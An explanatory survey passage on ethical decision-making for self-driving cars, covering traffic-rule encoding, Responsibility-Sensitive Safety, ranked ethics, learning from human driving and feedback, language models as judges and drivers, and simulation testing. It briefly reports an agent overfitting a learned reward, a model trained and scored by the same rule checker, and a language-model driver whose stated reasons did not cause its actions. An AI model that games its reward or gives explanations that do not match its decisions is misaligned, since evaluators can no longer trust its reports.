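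Censi and colleagues tried giving priority to lane-keeping and then to clearance in planning experiments for a nuTonomy research car overtaking a stationary vehicle. When lane-keeping had priority, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed, and when clearance had priority, it crossed the lane boundary. The same conflict arises when a car passes a cyclist beside a solid line, except that the cyclist can be hurt.

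When Censi and colleagues wrote, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen ranked groups. They argued that safety and liability priorities should come from regulation after public discussion, not from engineers. However, one fixed order may not suit every situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, lets priorities change with context, such as when an emergency vehicle is involved, and provides its own orderings only as reference baselines.

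### Turning traffic law into formulas

Before a planner can rank a traffic law, someone has to turn it into a calculation. Engineers often use temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. The minimum gap for passing a cyclist in a German town could become

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{passing a cyclist}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{gap}\ge 1.5\text{ m})$$

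where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment of the trajectory". Signal temporal logic also measures how far a trajectory is from complying, so a car that comes within 1.2 metres breaks this rule by 0.3 metres. Researchers have encoded interstate rules (2020) and intersection rules (2022) in temporal logic, both of which *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) cites.

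The standard measure of how badly a trajectory breaks a rule records only the size of the worst violation. A car that drifts over the lane boundary and returns can therefore get the same score as one that never returns, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*. They combine the size of a violation with its duration. They also warn against averaging across rules. If a trajectory breaks one rule by 100 and barely meets another, the average violation is about 50, which hides how serious the first violation is.

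Encoding a law also takes legal judgement. The formula for the passing gap doesn't specify when passing begins or whether to measure from the cyclist's handlebar or wheel. Someone must decide both before a planner can use the formula.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some legal duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care, are too vague to encode directly. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, interprets this duty mathematically. Under its rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a car must not run into the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly, or assume that others will give it right of way. It must take care where its view is limited and avoid any accident it can without causing another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic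 of duties and permissions, describes it as requiring cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\max,accel}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\,a_{\max,accel})^2}{2a_{\min,brake}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\max,brake}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at $a_{\max,brake}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\max,accel}$ for time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $a_{\min,brake}$. The subscript $+$ means that a negative result counts as zero.

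Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second). The inputs here are chosen for illustration: a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 8 for the rear car and 10 for the front car. The distance is then

$$6.94+0.25+13.86-9.65=11.4\text{ metres}$$

The earlier calculation from the German ordinance gave 9.4 metres. The extra 2 metres allow for the rear car still accelerating when the front car starts to brake. If the rear car's guaranteed braking were only 4 metres per second squared, it would need about 25 metres.

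Once the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within $\rho$ and then brake at $a_{\min,brake}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, to confirm the result for motion along the lane.

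The guarantee depends on the assumptions. A higher $a_{\max,brake}$ covers more drivers but makes the car more cautious. If the car had to allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 21 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to set the values.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers such assumptions without requiring RSS or any other model. It identifies what a safety model must make reasonable assumptions about in common scenarios, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake or how long another driver may take to respond, but it does not set the values. One manufacturer could assume that a cyclist accelerates sideways at no more than 1 metre per second squared and another could assume 3, and their cars would leave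 the cyclist very different gaps. An evaluator therefore needs the assumed values as well as a statement that the manufacturer follows the standard.

### An exception for the solid line

A car that puts the law first may follow a slow cyclist for kilometres because it would have to cross a solid line to pass. Developers could fix this by ranking progress above lane-keeping, as Halder and colleagues do in an example where the car crosses the lane boundary to pass a broken-down vehicle. But the same ranking would let the car cross the line to pass a cyclist even if this saved only one second.

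A narrower solution is to keep the order of priorities and write an exception into the rule. Legislators or a road authority would have to grant it, because a manufacturer cannot exempt its own cars from the law. The exception might read: "A car may cross a solid centre line to overtake a cyclist riding at less than half the speed limit, if it cannot leave the cyclist the minimum gap while staying in its lane and crossing endangers nobody."

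Before using the exception, the car must verify that:

- the exception applies on this road;
- the road user ahead is a cyclist riding below that speed, and shows no sign of turning across the car's path;
- the opposite lane will stay clear for the whole manoeuvre, even if a vehicle appears at the edge of the car's view;
- nobody is about to enter the road from a junction, crossing or driveway;
- there is room to return to the lane ahead of the cyclist and, until the car draws level with her, room to drop back behind.

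The check on the opposite lane needs a minimum distance of visible empty road. The 50 km/h overtake from the previous section takes about 3.1 seconds, during which the car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 43 metres. The car therefore needs to see at least 86 metres of empty road, or 103 metres if the oncoming driver might be doing 70 km/h. "Endangers nobody" also needs a numerical threshold, as it does in the German ordinance.

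If the car cannot confirm all of these points, it should wait. In the cyclist example, an oncoming car is close enough to hit, so the exception would not permit the middle or wide pass until that car had gone by. The automated car could then pass wide with far less danger to anyone.

### Ranked ethical concerns and reason-based shields

Developers can also rank ethical concerns. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) defines eight concerns and ranks them under each of five theories. The user selects a theory in advance, and the car applies that theory's ranking only when it cannot avoid a collision. The table shows the top four concerns.

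| Priority | Utilitarianism | Distributive justice | Kantian ethics | Altruism | Ethical egoism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm the fewest people | Do the least damage to people | Protect people outside | Protect people outside | Protect passengers |
| 2 | Do the least damage to people | Harm the fewest people | Harm the fewest people | Protect passengers | Protect people outside |
| 3 | Protect passengers (tied) | Protect passengers (tied) | Protect passengers | Harm the fewest people | Harm the fewest people |
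| 4 | Protect people outside (tied) | Protect people outside (tied) | Do the least damage to people | Do the least damage to people | Do the least damage to people |

In the first simulated crash, all five settings steered left. In the second, the utilitarian setting continued straight and harmed one person, while the altruist setting steered left to protect the pedestrians, at greater risk to the passengers.

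The thesis builds on a framework that Dennis and colleagues illustrated with an autonomous aircraft. Their software may take an unethical action only when no ethical action is available, and engineers can prove afterwards that it took the action it rated least unethical. Millan Blanquel restricts the user's choice to what the law allows, and lets the egoist setting apply only when equal numbers of people are at risk inside and outside the car. Even then, German law would not allow the car to rank other people's lives below its passengers'. One of the lower-ranked concerns also singles out children inside the vehicle, which is hard to reconcile with the German ban on weighting lives by personal features.

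A reason-based shield can act before a collision becomes unavoidable. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. Under its rules, the robot has a duty to wait if someone is on the bridge and a duty to rescue anyone who is drowning. The software identifies the facts, derives the duties, and checks whether one action can satisfy them all. If none can, the higher-ranked duty, here rescue, overrides the lower one. The shield then blocks every action that conflicts with the remaining duties, and the robot's learned policy chooses among the rest.

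A cyclist looking over her shoulder could trigger a duty for the car to hold back, and the shield would then block all three passes. A "moral judge", usually a person, can correct the software by telling it what it should have done and why. The software then adds a rule or a priority.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first implementation and tested it in simulated bridge worlds. Dargasz argues that an agent ranking rescue first could be justified in pushing one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Whether that is right surely depends on how likely each person is to drown, which the two rules leave out. Dargasz discusses the criticism that the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities. This neglect would matter even more on the road, where most duties concern small chances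 of harm.

### Ranking compared with weighting

Ranking is easier to explain than weighting. A cyclist can understand "avoid collisions before saving time" much more easily than a weight of 0.15. Halder and colleagues add that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. However, a rulebook with 200 rules and a threshold for each could be as hard for an outsider to follow as a cost function.

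When rules conflict, ranking also explains the result, because the higher rule decided it. But the planner ignores the size of the loss under the lower rule. A weighted sum accounts for the size of each loss, but it can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose a planner multiplies the cyclist's risk by a weight and adds the risks to the passenger and the oncoming driver, with no separate terms for equality or the worst-off person. Of the three passes, it picks the close one if the weight is below about 1.53 and the wide one if it is higher. No weight selects the middle pass, which gives all three people a risk of 5 or 6. A ranked rule can select it by capping the cyclist's risk at 6 and then minimising the risk to the others.

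Under a strict ranking, a tiny difference on a high-ranked rule can outweigh a large difference on a lower one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one trajectory has violation scores of 3.005 on the first rule and 100 on the second, while another has scores of 3.006 and 2. The planner chooses the first trajectory, accepting a violation 50 times as large on the second rule to gain 0.001 on the first. Halder and colleagues address this by grouping scores into intervals, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h counts the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, but exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse.

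With intervals and thresholds, this problem occurs at the boundaries. If the cap on the cyclist's risk is 5, the middle pass qualifies at 5 but fails at 5.01, a difference that sensor noise could easily produce. The same noise would barely change a weighted score, so it would affect the choice only if two trajectories were nearly tied.

The methods also differ when no trajectory meets every limit. A planner that only filters out trajectories that break a limit has none left to choose from. A rulebook never rejects a trajectory outright, so the car takes the one that breaks the highest-ranked rules least. A weighted sum also always selects a trajectory, but it may accept one grave violation to avoid several minor ones. Baum and colleagues' software chooses at random if duties conflict and neither has priority, which would be hard to defend to the person who fared worse.

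Halder and colleagues use ranking late in a longer sequence. The car first looks for a trajectory that meets every rule, and may then try to repair one that falls short. If both steps fail, it selects the trajectory with the least serious violations, which a safety operator or an automated check must approve. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. No such manoeuvre exists in a dilemma case, so the developer has to decide in advance what the car will do.

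### Blame and avoidable harm

A car that puts avoiding blame first may allow harm that it could have reduced. In an experiment by Censi and colleagues, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second detects two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one coming the wrong way in its lane and the other in the opposite lane. The researchers limited the car's braking so that it could not avoid a collision, but swerving into the opposite lane gives it more distance to slow down. The car swerves when its planner treats all collisions alike, but when the planner ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

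The same worry applies to cyclists. If a rider swerves around a pothole more sharply than the RSS parameters allow for, the model classifies her as the one who responded improperly, although many drivers would have left her more room.

Defenders of RSS can reply that when someone else responds improperly and a collision is coming, the car must still brake or steer away if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. The car would have to move over for the swerving cyclist if the space beside it were free. In the experiment, however, moving over would mean hitting a driver who had done nothing wrong, and Lawlor's argument against moving danger onto others supports staying in the lane.

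This is a good reply only where the car can avoid the collision altogether, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an evasive manoeuvre as one that does so. The extra duty does not cover a swerve that would only turn a fatal impact into a survivable one. Censi and colleagues' rulebook covers part of this gap with a lower-ranked rule that reduces the severity of collisions caused by others. A developer who thinks that saving a life matters more than avoiding blame could rank a rule against likely deaths above both collision rules. Where the law allowed it, the car would then cause a minor collision to prevent a fatal one.

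## Learning the rules from human driving and human feedback

The planners in the last two sections follow rules that people wrote down. A developer can instead train a network on how people drive, or on which driving they say is better, so that it learns the trade-offs from that data. This can capture habits that nobody thought to write down, such as easing off when a cyclist looks over her shoulder. But the network learns from everything those people did or said, including their mistakes.

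### What each method takes from people

Imitation learning trains a network to reproduce recorded driving. The network receives roughly what the driver saw and outputs an action, such as a steering angle, and training reduces the difference between that action and the driver's. The drivers' recorded actions are its only source of moral information from people. Its typical failure is copying common violations, such as passing cyclists closer than the law allows.

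A network trained to imitate drivers can also learn an action that no driver took. Suppose half the drivers stay directly behind a cyclist and half move out two metres to pass. If the network's inputs don't distinguish the two groups, the output with the smallest average squared error is one metre out, which is a close pass.

Reward inference, usually called inverse reinforcement learning, estimates a driver's goals by searching for a cost function under which the recorded driving would have been a good choice. In the cyclist example, the close pass adds 11.6 units of total risk compared with waiting, and saves 20 seconds. A driver who passes in that case, but waits when passing would save only 10 seconds, behaves as if avoiding one unit of risk were worth between 0.86 and 1.72 seconds. The developer can then apply that value on roads the recordings don't cover.

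This method fails when it treats a driver's mistake as evidence of his values. If the driver had misjudged the danger, the method would still infer that he cared little about the cyclist. Many cost functions also fit the same driving, including one that is zero everywhere, so the developer has to make assumptions about what drivers care about.

In preference learning, people compare two trajectories and say which is better, so they can reject behaviour that is common on the road. The Bradley-Terry model converts their answers into scores:

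$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

$P(A\succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the trajectories' scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' answers as closely as possible. If the wide pass scores 1.5 and the close pass 0.5, the difference is 1, and the model predicts that a rater will prefer the wide pass about 73% of the time.

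The percentage depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, so the model cannot record that a rater found both passes unacceptable. It also doesn't reflect how strongly each person feels. With the 90 drivers and 10 cyclists from the earlier survey example, the close pass scores about 2.2 points higher, however strongly the cyclists object.

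Developers then need a policy that chooses actions with high scores. They often train it with reinforcement learning, in which the policy tries actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA. More than 80% relied on methods that learn by trial and error without first modelling how the environment responds. One such method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy.

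### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice and colleagues applied preference learning to dilemma cases. Their Ethical Decision Head takes over only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and chooses whether to maintain course, swerve left or swerve right. It receives 40 numbers about the scene, including the car's speed and how many pedestrians each action would hit. The researchers wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing.

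A codebook specified the correct action in each scenario. For the utilitarian agent, this was the action that hit the fewest pedestrians, which meant swerving left in 100 scenarios, maintaining course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Two graders applied the codebook, and the researchers revised it where the graders disagreed. Separately, two raters from a college population, with no formal exposure to utilitarian or Kantian ethics, compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethically appropriate one. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on these comparisons. The agent's reward combined the model's score, weighted 0.7, with a fixed safety term, weighted 0.3.

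After two million steps of PPO training, the utilitarian agent chose the codebook's action in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). It never swerved left, although a program that always did so would have matched half of the labels in the full set. In about half the scenarios, the agent chose what the researchers call self-sacrifice over minimising casualties.

The researchers then removed the human feedback and trained the agent directly on a reward from the simulated environment. Accuracy peaked at 90.3%, so the network could learn the task, and the problem probably came from the learned reward. However, the paper reports this peak from a training curve and not as a test score, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable.

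Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded perceived heroism and that the agent learned this preference faithfully. Rewarding what raters find admirable is the characteristic failure of preference learning and is plausible here, but the evidence for it is thin. None of the three actions is called self-sacrifice, and the paper never defines the term. The codebook counts only pedestrians, so an agent that spared them at its passengers' expense should have scored as correct. This makes it hard to tell what the agent was doing in those scenarios.

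The researchers also suggest that the raters disliked actively redirecting harm. That would explain an agent that stayed on course, but this one still swerved right. Overfitting may explain the swerve instead. During training, the learned reward levelled off while the true results kept getting worse, which the researchers interpret as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers. If so, the agent did not faithfully learn anyone's morality.

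With only two raters, we cannot separate personal taste from a widely shared intuition. The researchers also do not report how often the two agreed. If they often disagreed, the model was blending two conflicting views. The researchers kept no reliability statistics for the graders either, so we don't know how much the "correct" answers depended on who applied the codebook. The test set was also small, and a score of 17 out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 27% to 58%. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters, the missing grader statistics and the size of the dataset.

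The comparison with the "Kantian" agent does not help, because that agent only had to hold its course every time, while the utilitarian agent had to choose among three actions. The researchers reasonably treat the Kantian run as a check that their software worked, but they also describe the results as a difference in how learnable the two theories are. The label, which counts every swerve as wrong, is also doubtful as Kantian ethics. The study's own formula for a Kantian penalty, which was switched off by default, applies only to swerves that hit someone, so it would allow a swerve into an empty lane.

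### Adding traffic rules to imitation

A model trained by imitation can copy traffic violations. One remedy is to keep the imitation training and add written rules to the reward. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*. Their model takes a camera image, the car's state and a navigation instruction, and outputs throttle, steering and a written explanation. They first trained it on about 20,000 images to imitate an automated agent driving in the CARLA simulator. The agent followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

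The researchers then turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks, covering safe speed, following distance and giving way to people at junctions and crossings. For each image, the model proposed four actions. A simple motion model projected each one forward, and the software scored the result:

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r} s_r+0.05\,\frac{n_{pass}}{n}-\lVert a-a^*\rVert^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_r$ is +1 if the action $a$ satisfies rule $r$ and −1 if it breaks it, and $n_{pass}$ is the number of rules satisfied. The last term, the imitation penalty, grows as $a$ moves away from the demonstrator's action $a^*$, which discourages the model from satisfying the rules by driving strangely.

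Because the reward is averaged over the rules that apply, giving way to a child adds less to it when more rules apply. Obeying the giving-way rule instead of breaking it adds 2.05 to the reward if no other rule applies, but only 0.68 if the other two also apply. The Munich planner's averages similarly gave a cyclist less weight when there were more bystanders.

The researchers compared three versions of the training method. The table shows the best version's average score on each rule in the situations where that rule applied, from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always satisfied).

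| Rule | Imitation only | With rule feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, but overall rates can be misleading to evaluators. The model that scored 92.9% failed every giving-way check, and giving-way situations were too rare in the test data to lower its total much.

The imitation-only model also drove at a suitable speed on icy roads in only 43.6% of cases, and rule feedback raised this to 100%. Dagda and colleagues attribute the lower figure to demonstrations that did not always follow the rules.

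They also conclude that each rule mainly taught the behaviour it describes, but their figures are less clear. Giving-way violations rose from 0% to 6.1% when they left the giving-way rule out of the reward, but also rose to 5.4% when they kept that rule and left out the speed rule. The rules seem to have worked together in a way the study doesn't explain.

The same rule checker trained the model and scored it, so the results show that the model learned to satisfy the checker. A separate vision model identifies what is in the scene for the checker. If the vision model misses a pedestrian, the checker does not apply the giving-way rule and records no violation. The check also tests only whether the car begins to slow down, so a car could pass the check and still stop too late.

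The reward does not include completing the journey either, and the best version braked more and accelerated less than the other two. The test was open-loop, so it could not show whether this caution would hold up traffic.

### Learning a norm instead of copying behaviour

Human driving norms are shared expectations about how people should drive. Some are not in any traffic code, and they may differ from the law and from what most drivers do. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such norms from 3,456 short games between 96 people. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, using two keys to change speed, and each tried to cross an intersection first. Each started with 50 points, lost some while changing speed, and gained 50 for crossing first. A collision left the car's player with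 −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150.

The researchers compared games that went smoothly with games that did not and identified three principles:

- **Outcome predictability.** In good games it soon becomes clear who will go first. The researchers measured the uncertainty with entropy, $h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where the $p_i$ are the probabilities of the pedestrian going first, the car going first and a collision. If all three are equally likely, $h$ is 1.58. At 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 0.57.
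- **Value alignment.** One player claims priority and the other gives way. An angle of 0° describes a player who cares only about their own points, and 90° one who cares only about the other's. In good games the two angles add up to about 90°. The sum is lower when both push ahead and higher when both hang back.
- **Advantage awareness.** The player with the better starting position or speed usually goes first.

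The researchers wrote these principles into prompts for five language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small, fast policies to copy one model's decisions, those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and had people play against the policies. With the principles in the prompt, the policy and its human partner together scored nearly four times as much as with a plain description of the game, and 43% more than two people playing each other. They scored only 12% more than with a prompt that put avoiding collisions first, so a much simpler instruction produced most of the improvement over the plain prompt.

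Yang and colleagues also trained four imitation agents on the human games, and none matched the norm-guided policy. The agent trained only on the smoothest games did worse than those also trained on poorer ones, apparently because its training data had no examples of players recovering from a bad start. A developer who removes all the bad driving from a training set may also remove the examples of how to recover from it.

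The researchers conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination, but four small agents in a keyboard game are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The human baseline may also have been easy to beat, because participants' pay depended on their rank against each other, so they had little reason to help a partner score well.

A rule writer should be more worried about the content of the third principle. Even from equal starting conditions, the car was more likely to go first, which Yang and colleagues link to the pedestrian's larger penalty for a collision. The norm therefore gives priority to the party with less to lose. The Highway Code principle behind Dagda and colleagues' third check does the opposite, giving more responsibility to road users who can do more harm. An accurately learned norm can still be unfair, and a car that follows this one would use the pedestrian's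 fear of being hit to go first.

### Language models as moral judges

Developers could also ask a language model what the car should do, since its training text includes a great deal of what people have written about right and wrong. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) compares the choices of 52 such models with human preferences, using dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine. It estimates how much each of nine features, such as age or number of people, changed the probability that a model would spare someone.

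Most models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but some did so more strongly. GPT-4's preference for the larger group was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. This means GPT-4 spared the larger group more than 95% of the time, while people spared it about 80% of the time. A car that used such a model would apply a majority view almost as a fixed rule.

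The language models' answers also changed between versions, which is the characteristic failure of language models as judges. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash was about 70 percentage points more likely to spare passengers than pedestrians, and the next was about 70 points more likely to spare pedestrians. An early version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who obeyed the law, but later versions were almost neutral. Newer models have replaced all of these, but a manufacturer that updates a language model in its cars could still unintentionally change whom the cars protect, so it would need to repeat its ethical tests after every update.

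Larger models tend to be closer to the human averages. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each one he calculated the distance $D$ between its nine preferences and the human ones, and found that it shrinks slowly with model size $S$:

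$$D\propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human averages, so halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that reason at length before answering were closer still, especially the smaller ones, but release date made no detectable difference. Takemoto used estimates for models whose companies do not publish their sizes.

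He calls the larger models more reliable because their distances from the human averages varied less. A car needs more than that. Two large models can be equally far from the human averages and still disagree about whom to spare, and the study did not test whether a model gives the same answer when someone rewords the question. The human averages, which come mostly from Western respondents, are also a poor target because they include the age preference that German law forbids a car to act on.

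### Language models as drivers

A language model can also choose the car's actions in ordinary driving. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built around Chinese philosophy. The researchers used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the keywords by hand to ten principles, including benevolence, propriety and moderation. They then had a language model draft 135 example cases, which they reviewed. Each case has a traffic scene, the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and an action.

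At each step, the system finds the three cases whose vehicles have the most similar positions and speeds, and adds them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt. The model writes its reasoning, then picks one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lane. In a simulated motorway test, a run succeeded if the car made 30 decisions, one per simulated second, without a collision. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

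| System | Lightest traffic | Middle | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Principles in the prompt, no example cases | 92.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Example cases without the principles | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Example cases with an instruction to drive conservatively | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |
| Best competing system | 85.0 | 63.5 | 47.0 |

The principles seem to affect how the car drives. With them, it crashed less often, changed lanes less and drove more slowly relative to the traffic. A general instruction to be cautious worked equally well in light traffic but much worse in dense traffic. Removing the principles also meant generating new reasoning and actions for the example cases, which may account for some of the difference, and the five-point gap in the densest traffic could be due to chance.

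None of this is close to ready for use on roads. Even the full system crashed in 7% to 28% of half-minute runs. It also took about 20 seconds on average to make each decision, and a car at 100 km/h travels more than 500 metres in that time. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the system is too slow for real-time control.

A different problem is that the explanations give reasons that did not cause the car's actions, which is the characteristic failure of a language model used as a driver. In one example, the car stays in its lane, and the explanation cites wisdom, propriety, moderation, empathy, righteousness and benevolence. A planner without Confucian principles would also have stayed in its lane, because another vehicle was only 4.2 metres ahead in the left lane, the right lane offered no advantage, and the gap in front was ample.

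The researchers also used an automated evaluator to score 40 of the system's responses for conformity with Confucian values, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. But the prompt had asked the model to reason from those values, so a high score mainly shows that it followed the instruction. Like scores for the moral stage of an explanation, these scores measure the language and are weak evidence of how the system drives.

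An evaluator could test a stated reason, such as propriety, by removing that principle from the example cases and rerunning the scene several times, much like the earlier test without the van. Bi and colleagues removed all the principles at once and compared average results, so their comparison cannot show why the car took any particular action.

The model in their system outputs its reasoning before an action, so the reasoning could affect the choice of action. Dagda and colleagues' model instead produces the driving and the explanation through separate outputs, so the explanation cannot have caused the action it accompanies.

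## Testing a rule in simulation before it reaches the road

Evaluators can simulate a car behind a cyclist a million times without endangering anyone. To test a rule this way, they turn it into measurable claims, choose scenarios, set the baselines, run closed-loop tests and examine the failures. They then repeat the tests after every software change.

### Turning the rule into claims

A testable claim names a situation, a quantity, a limit, and how often the car may miss the limit. "The car passes cyclists considerately" is not testable, because no result would clearly contradict it. For a town road with a dashed centre line, one testable claim might be that the car leaves the cyclist at least 1.5 metres on every pass, and another that it hits no more than two cyclists per million passes. If a car met the first claim but failed the second, that would suggest that the rule itself is too weak.

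The evaluator should set the limits before seeing any results. The limits also determine how much testing is necessary. To show with 95% confidence that a car hits no more than two cyclists per million passes, the evaluator needs about 1.5 million passes without a hit. That result applies to real roads only if the simulated passes are a fair sample of real ones and the simulated cyclists behave like real cyclists.

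### Where the scenarios come from

Traffic recordings show how people drive, but most recorded traffic is uneventful. Crash reports describe dangerous situations but leave out similar ones that ended safely, so they cannot show how often a situation leads to a crash. Experts can add situations found in neither source, but only those they think of. Baby, Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues (2024), in *Development and classification of autonomous vehicle's ambiguous driving scenario*, drew on published research and interviews with industry experts to write 28 ambiguous scenarios, then asked 548 users to assess them.

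Automated search can find some of those cases by varying a scene until the planner fails. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which up to two vehicles at a time behave adversarially toward the car. *From Words to Collisions* (2025) uses a language model to generate dangerous scenes. Such searches can produce crashes that no car could have avoided, and they do not show how often a scene would occur on the road.

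The mix of test scenes can change which planner looks safer. Suppose planner A hits 10 cyclists per million passes when there is oncoming traffic and 2 when there is none, while planner B hits 4 and 3. If half the test scenes have oncoming traffic, A averages 6 and B averages 3.5. If only 5% of real passes have it, A averages 2.4 and B about 3.1, so A is safer on the road. An evaluator can use a set of hard scenes to find failures, but needs realistic frequencies to estimate how many people a rule would hurt. In the test by Tolksdorf and colleagues, 80% of the scenes were T-junctions, which is unlike most driving.

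Tolksdorf and colleagues took their scenes from CommonRoad, a free library for testing planners. In *CommonRoad*, Althoff, Koschi and Manzinger define each benchmark as a combination of a vehicle model, a cost function and a scenario, with an ID such as PM2:JB1:OV001 that lets other researchers rebuild it exactly. They included hand-made scenes because recorded ones are rarely dangerous. The library has since grown to include automatically generated scenes, as well as more than 1,800 scenes released in 2020 in which other road users react to the car. An evaluator can compare two ethical rules by changing only the cost function and keeping the scene and vehicle the same.

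The library's usual scores are less suitable for that purpose. *Results of the 2023 CommonRoad Motion Planning Competition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Kochdumper, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the cost function that the competition's jury chose. Driving one metre from the lane centre adds 5 points per second. If this widens the car's gap to a cyclist from one metre to two, the wider gap subtracts only about 1.2 points per second. The function also treats a cyclist like a parked truck at the same distance. It may be reasonable for comparing planning methods, but it rewards close passes as long as the car doesn't hit anyone.

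### Baselines and measures

Testers need to compare a rule's results with baselines run on the same scenes. Useful baselines include the previous software version, the same planner without its ethical terms, and a car that always waits behind the cyclist. Comparison with the waiting car helps identify rules that look safe only because the car hardly moves. A reference driver can also be a baseline, and the next section discusses the comparison with people.

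| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | Add up everyone's risk | Who bears it |
| Highest individual risk | Take the highest figure in each run | How many others are almost as badly off |
| Risk by type of road user | Total the risk to cyclists, pedestrians and car occupants separately | Differences within each group |
| Rule violations | Record their number, size and duration | Whether there was a good reason |
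| Delay | Compare journey times with a baseline | Time lost by drivers behind, unless the evaluator adds it |
| No acceptable action | Count the planning steps at which no trajectory meets every limit | Whether the car's earlier driving caused the problem |

The last measure needs the most care. A company can improve it by loosening the limits, so the limits have to stay the same across versions. For each case, the evaluator should also check whether a different choice a few seconds earlier would have left the car an acceptable option. Published results often lack the detail needed for this check. Frenetix, the planner that won the 2023 competition, solved 1,539 of 1,750 scenarios in a separate test, but the report does not separate the other 211 into infeasible scenes, collisions and timeouts.

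Familiar safety measures can also miss a close pass. Time to collision is the time until two road users would hit each other if they kept their current course and speed. It is infinite while a car passes a cyclist on a parallel course, even with a gap of 20 centimetres. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a scene in which a simulated car with no ethical constraints started to overtake a cyclist as soon as the time to collision became infinite, and left an uncomfortably small gap. An evaluator should therefore also record the smallest sideways gap.

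If the evaluator uses the planner's own risk model, as both the Munich group and Tolksdorf and colleagues did, the risk figures are unreliable because the test cannot detect the model's errors. A second harm model fitted to different crash records would be a better check, as would counting simulated collisions, provided the evaluator keeps the failed runs. *World Models as Adversaries* gives a planner a score of zero for a scene it fails to complete, but averages some other statistics over completed runs only. Averaging risk that way could leave out the worst runs.

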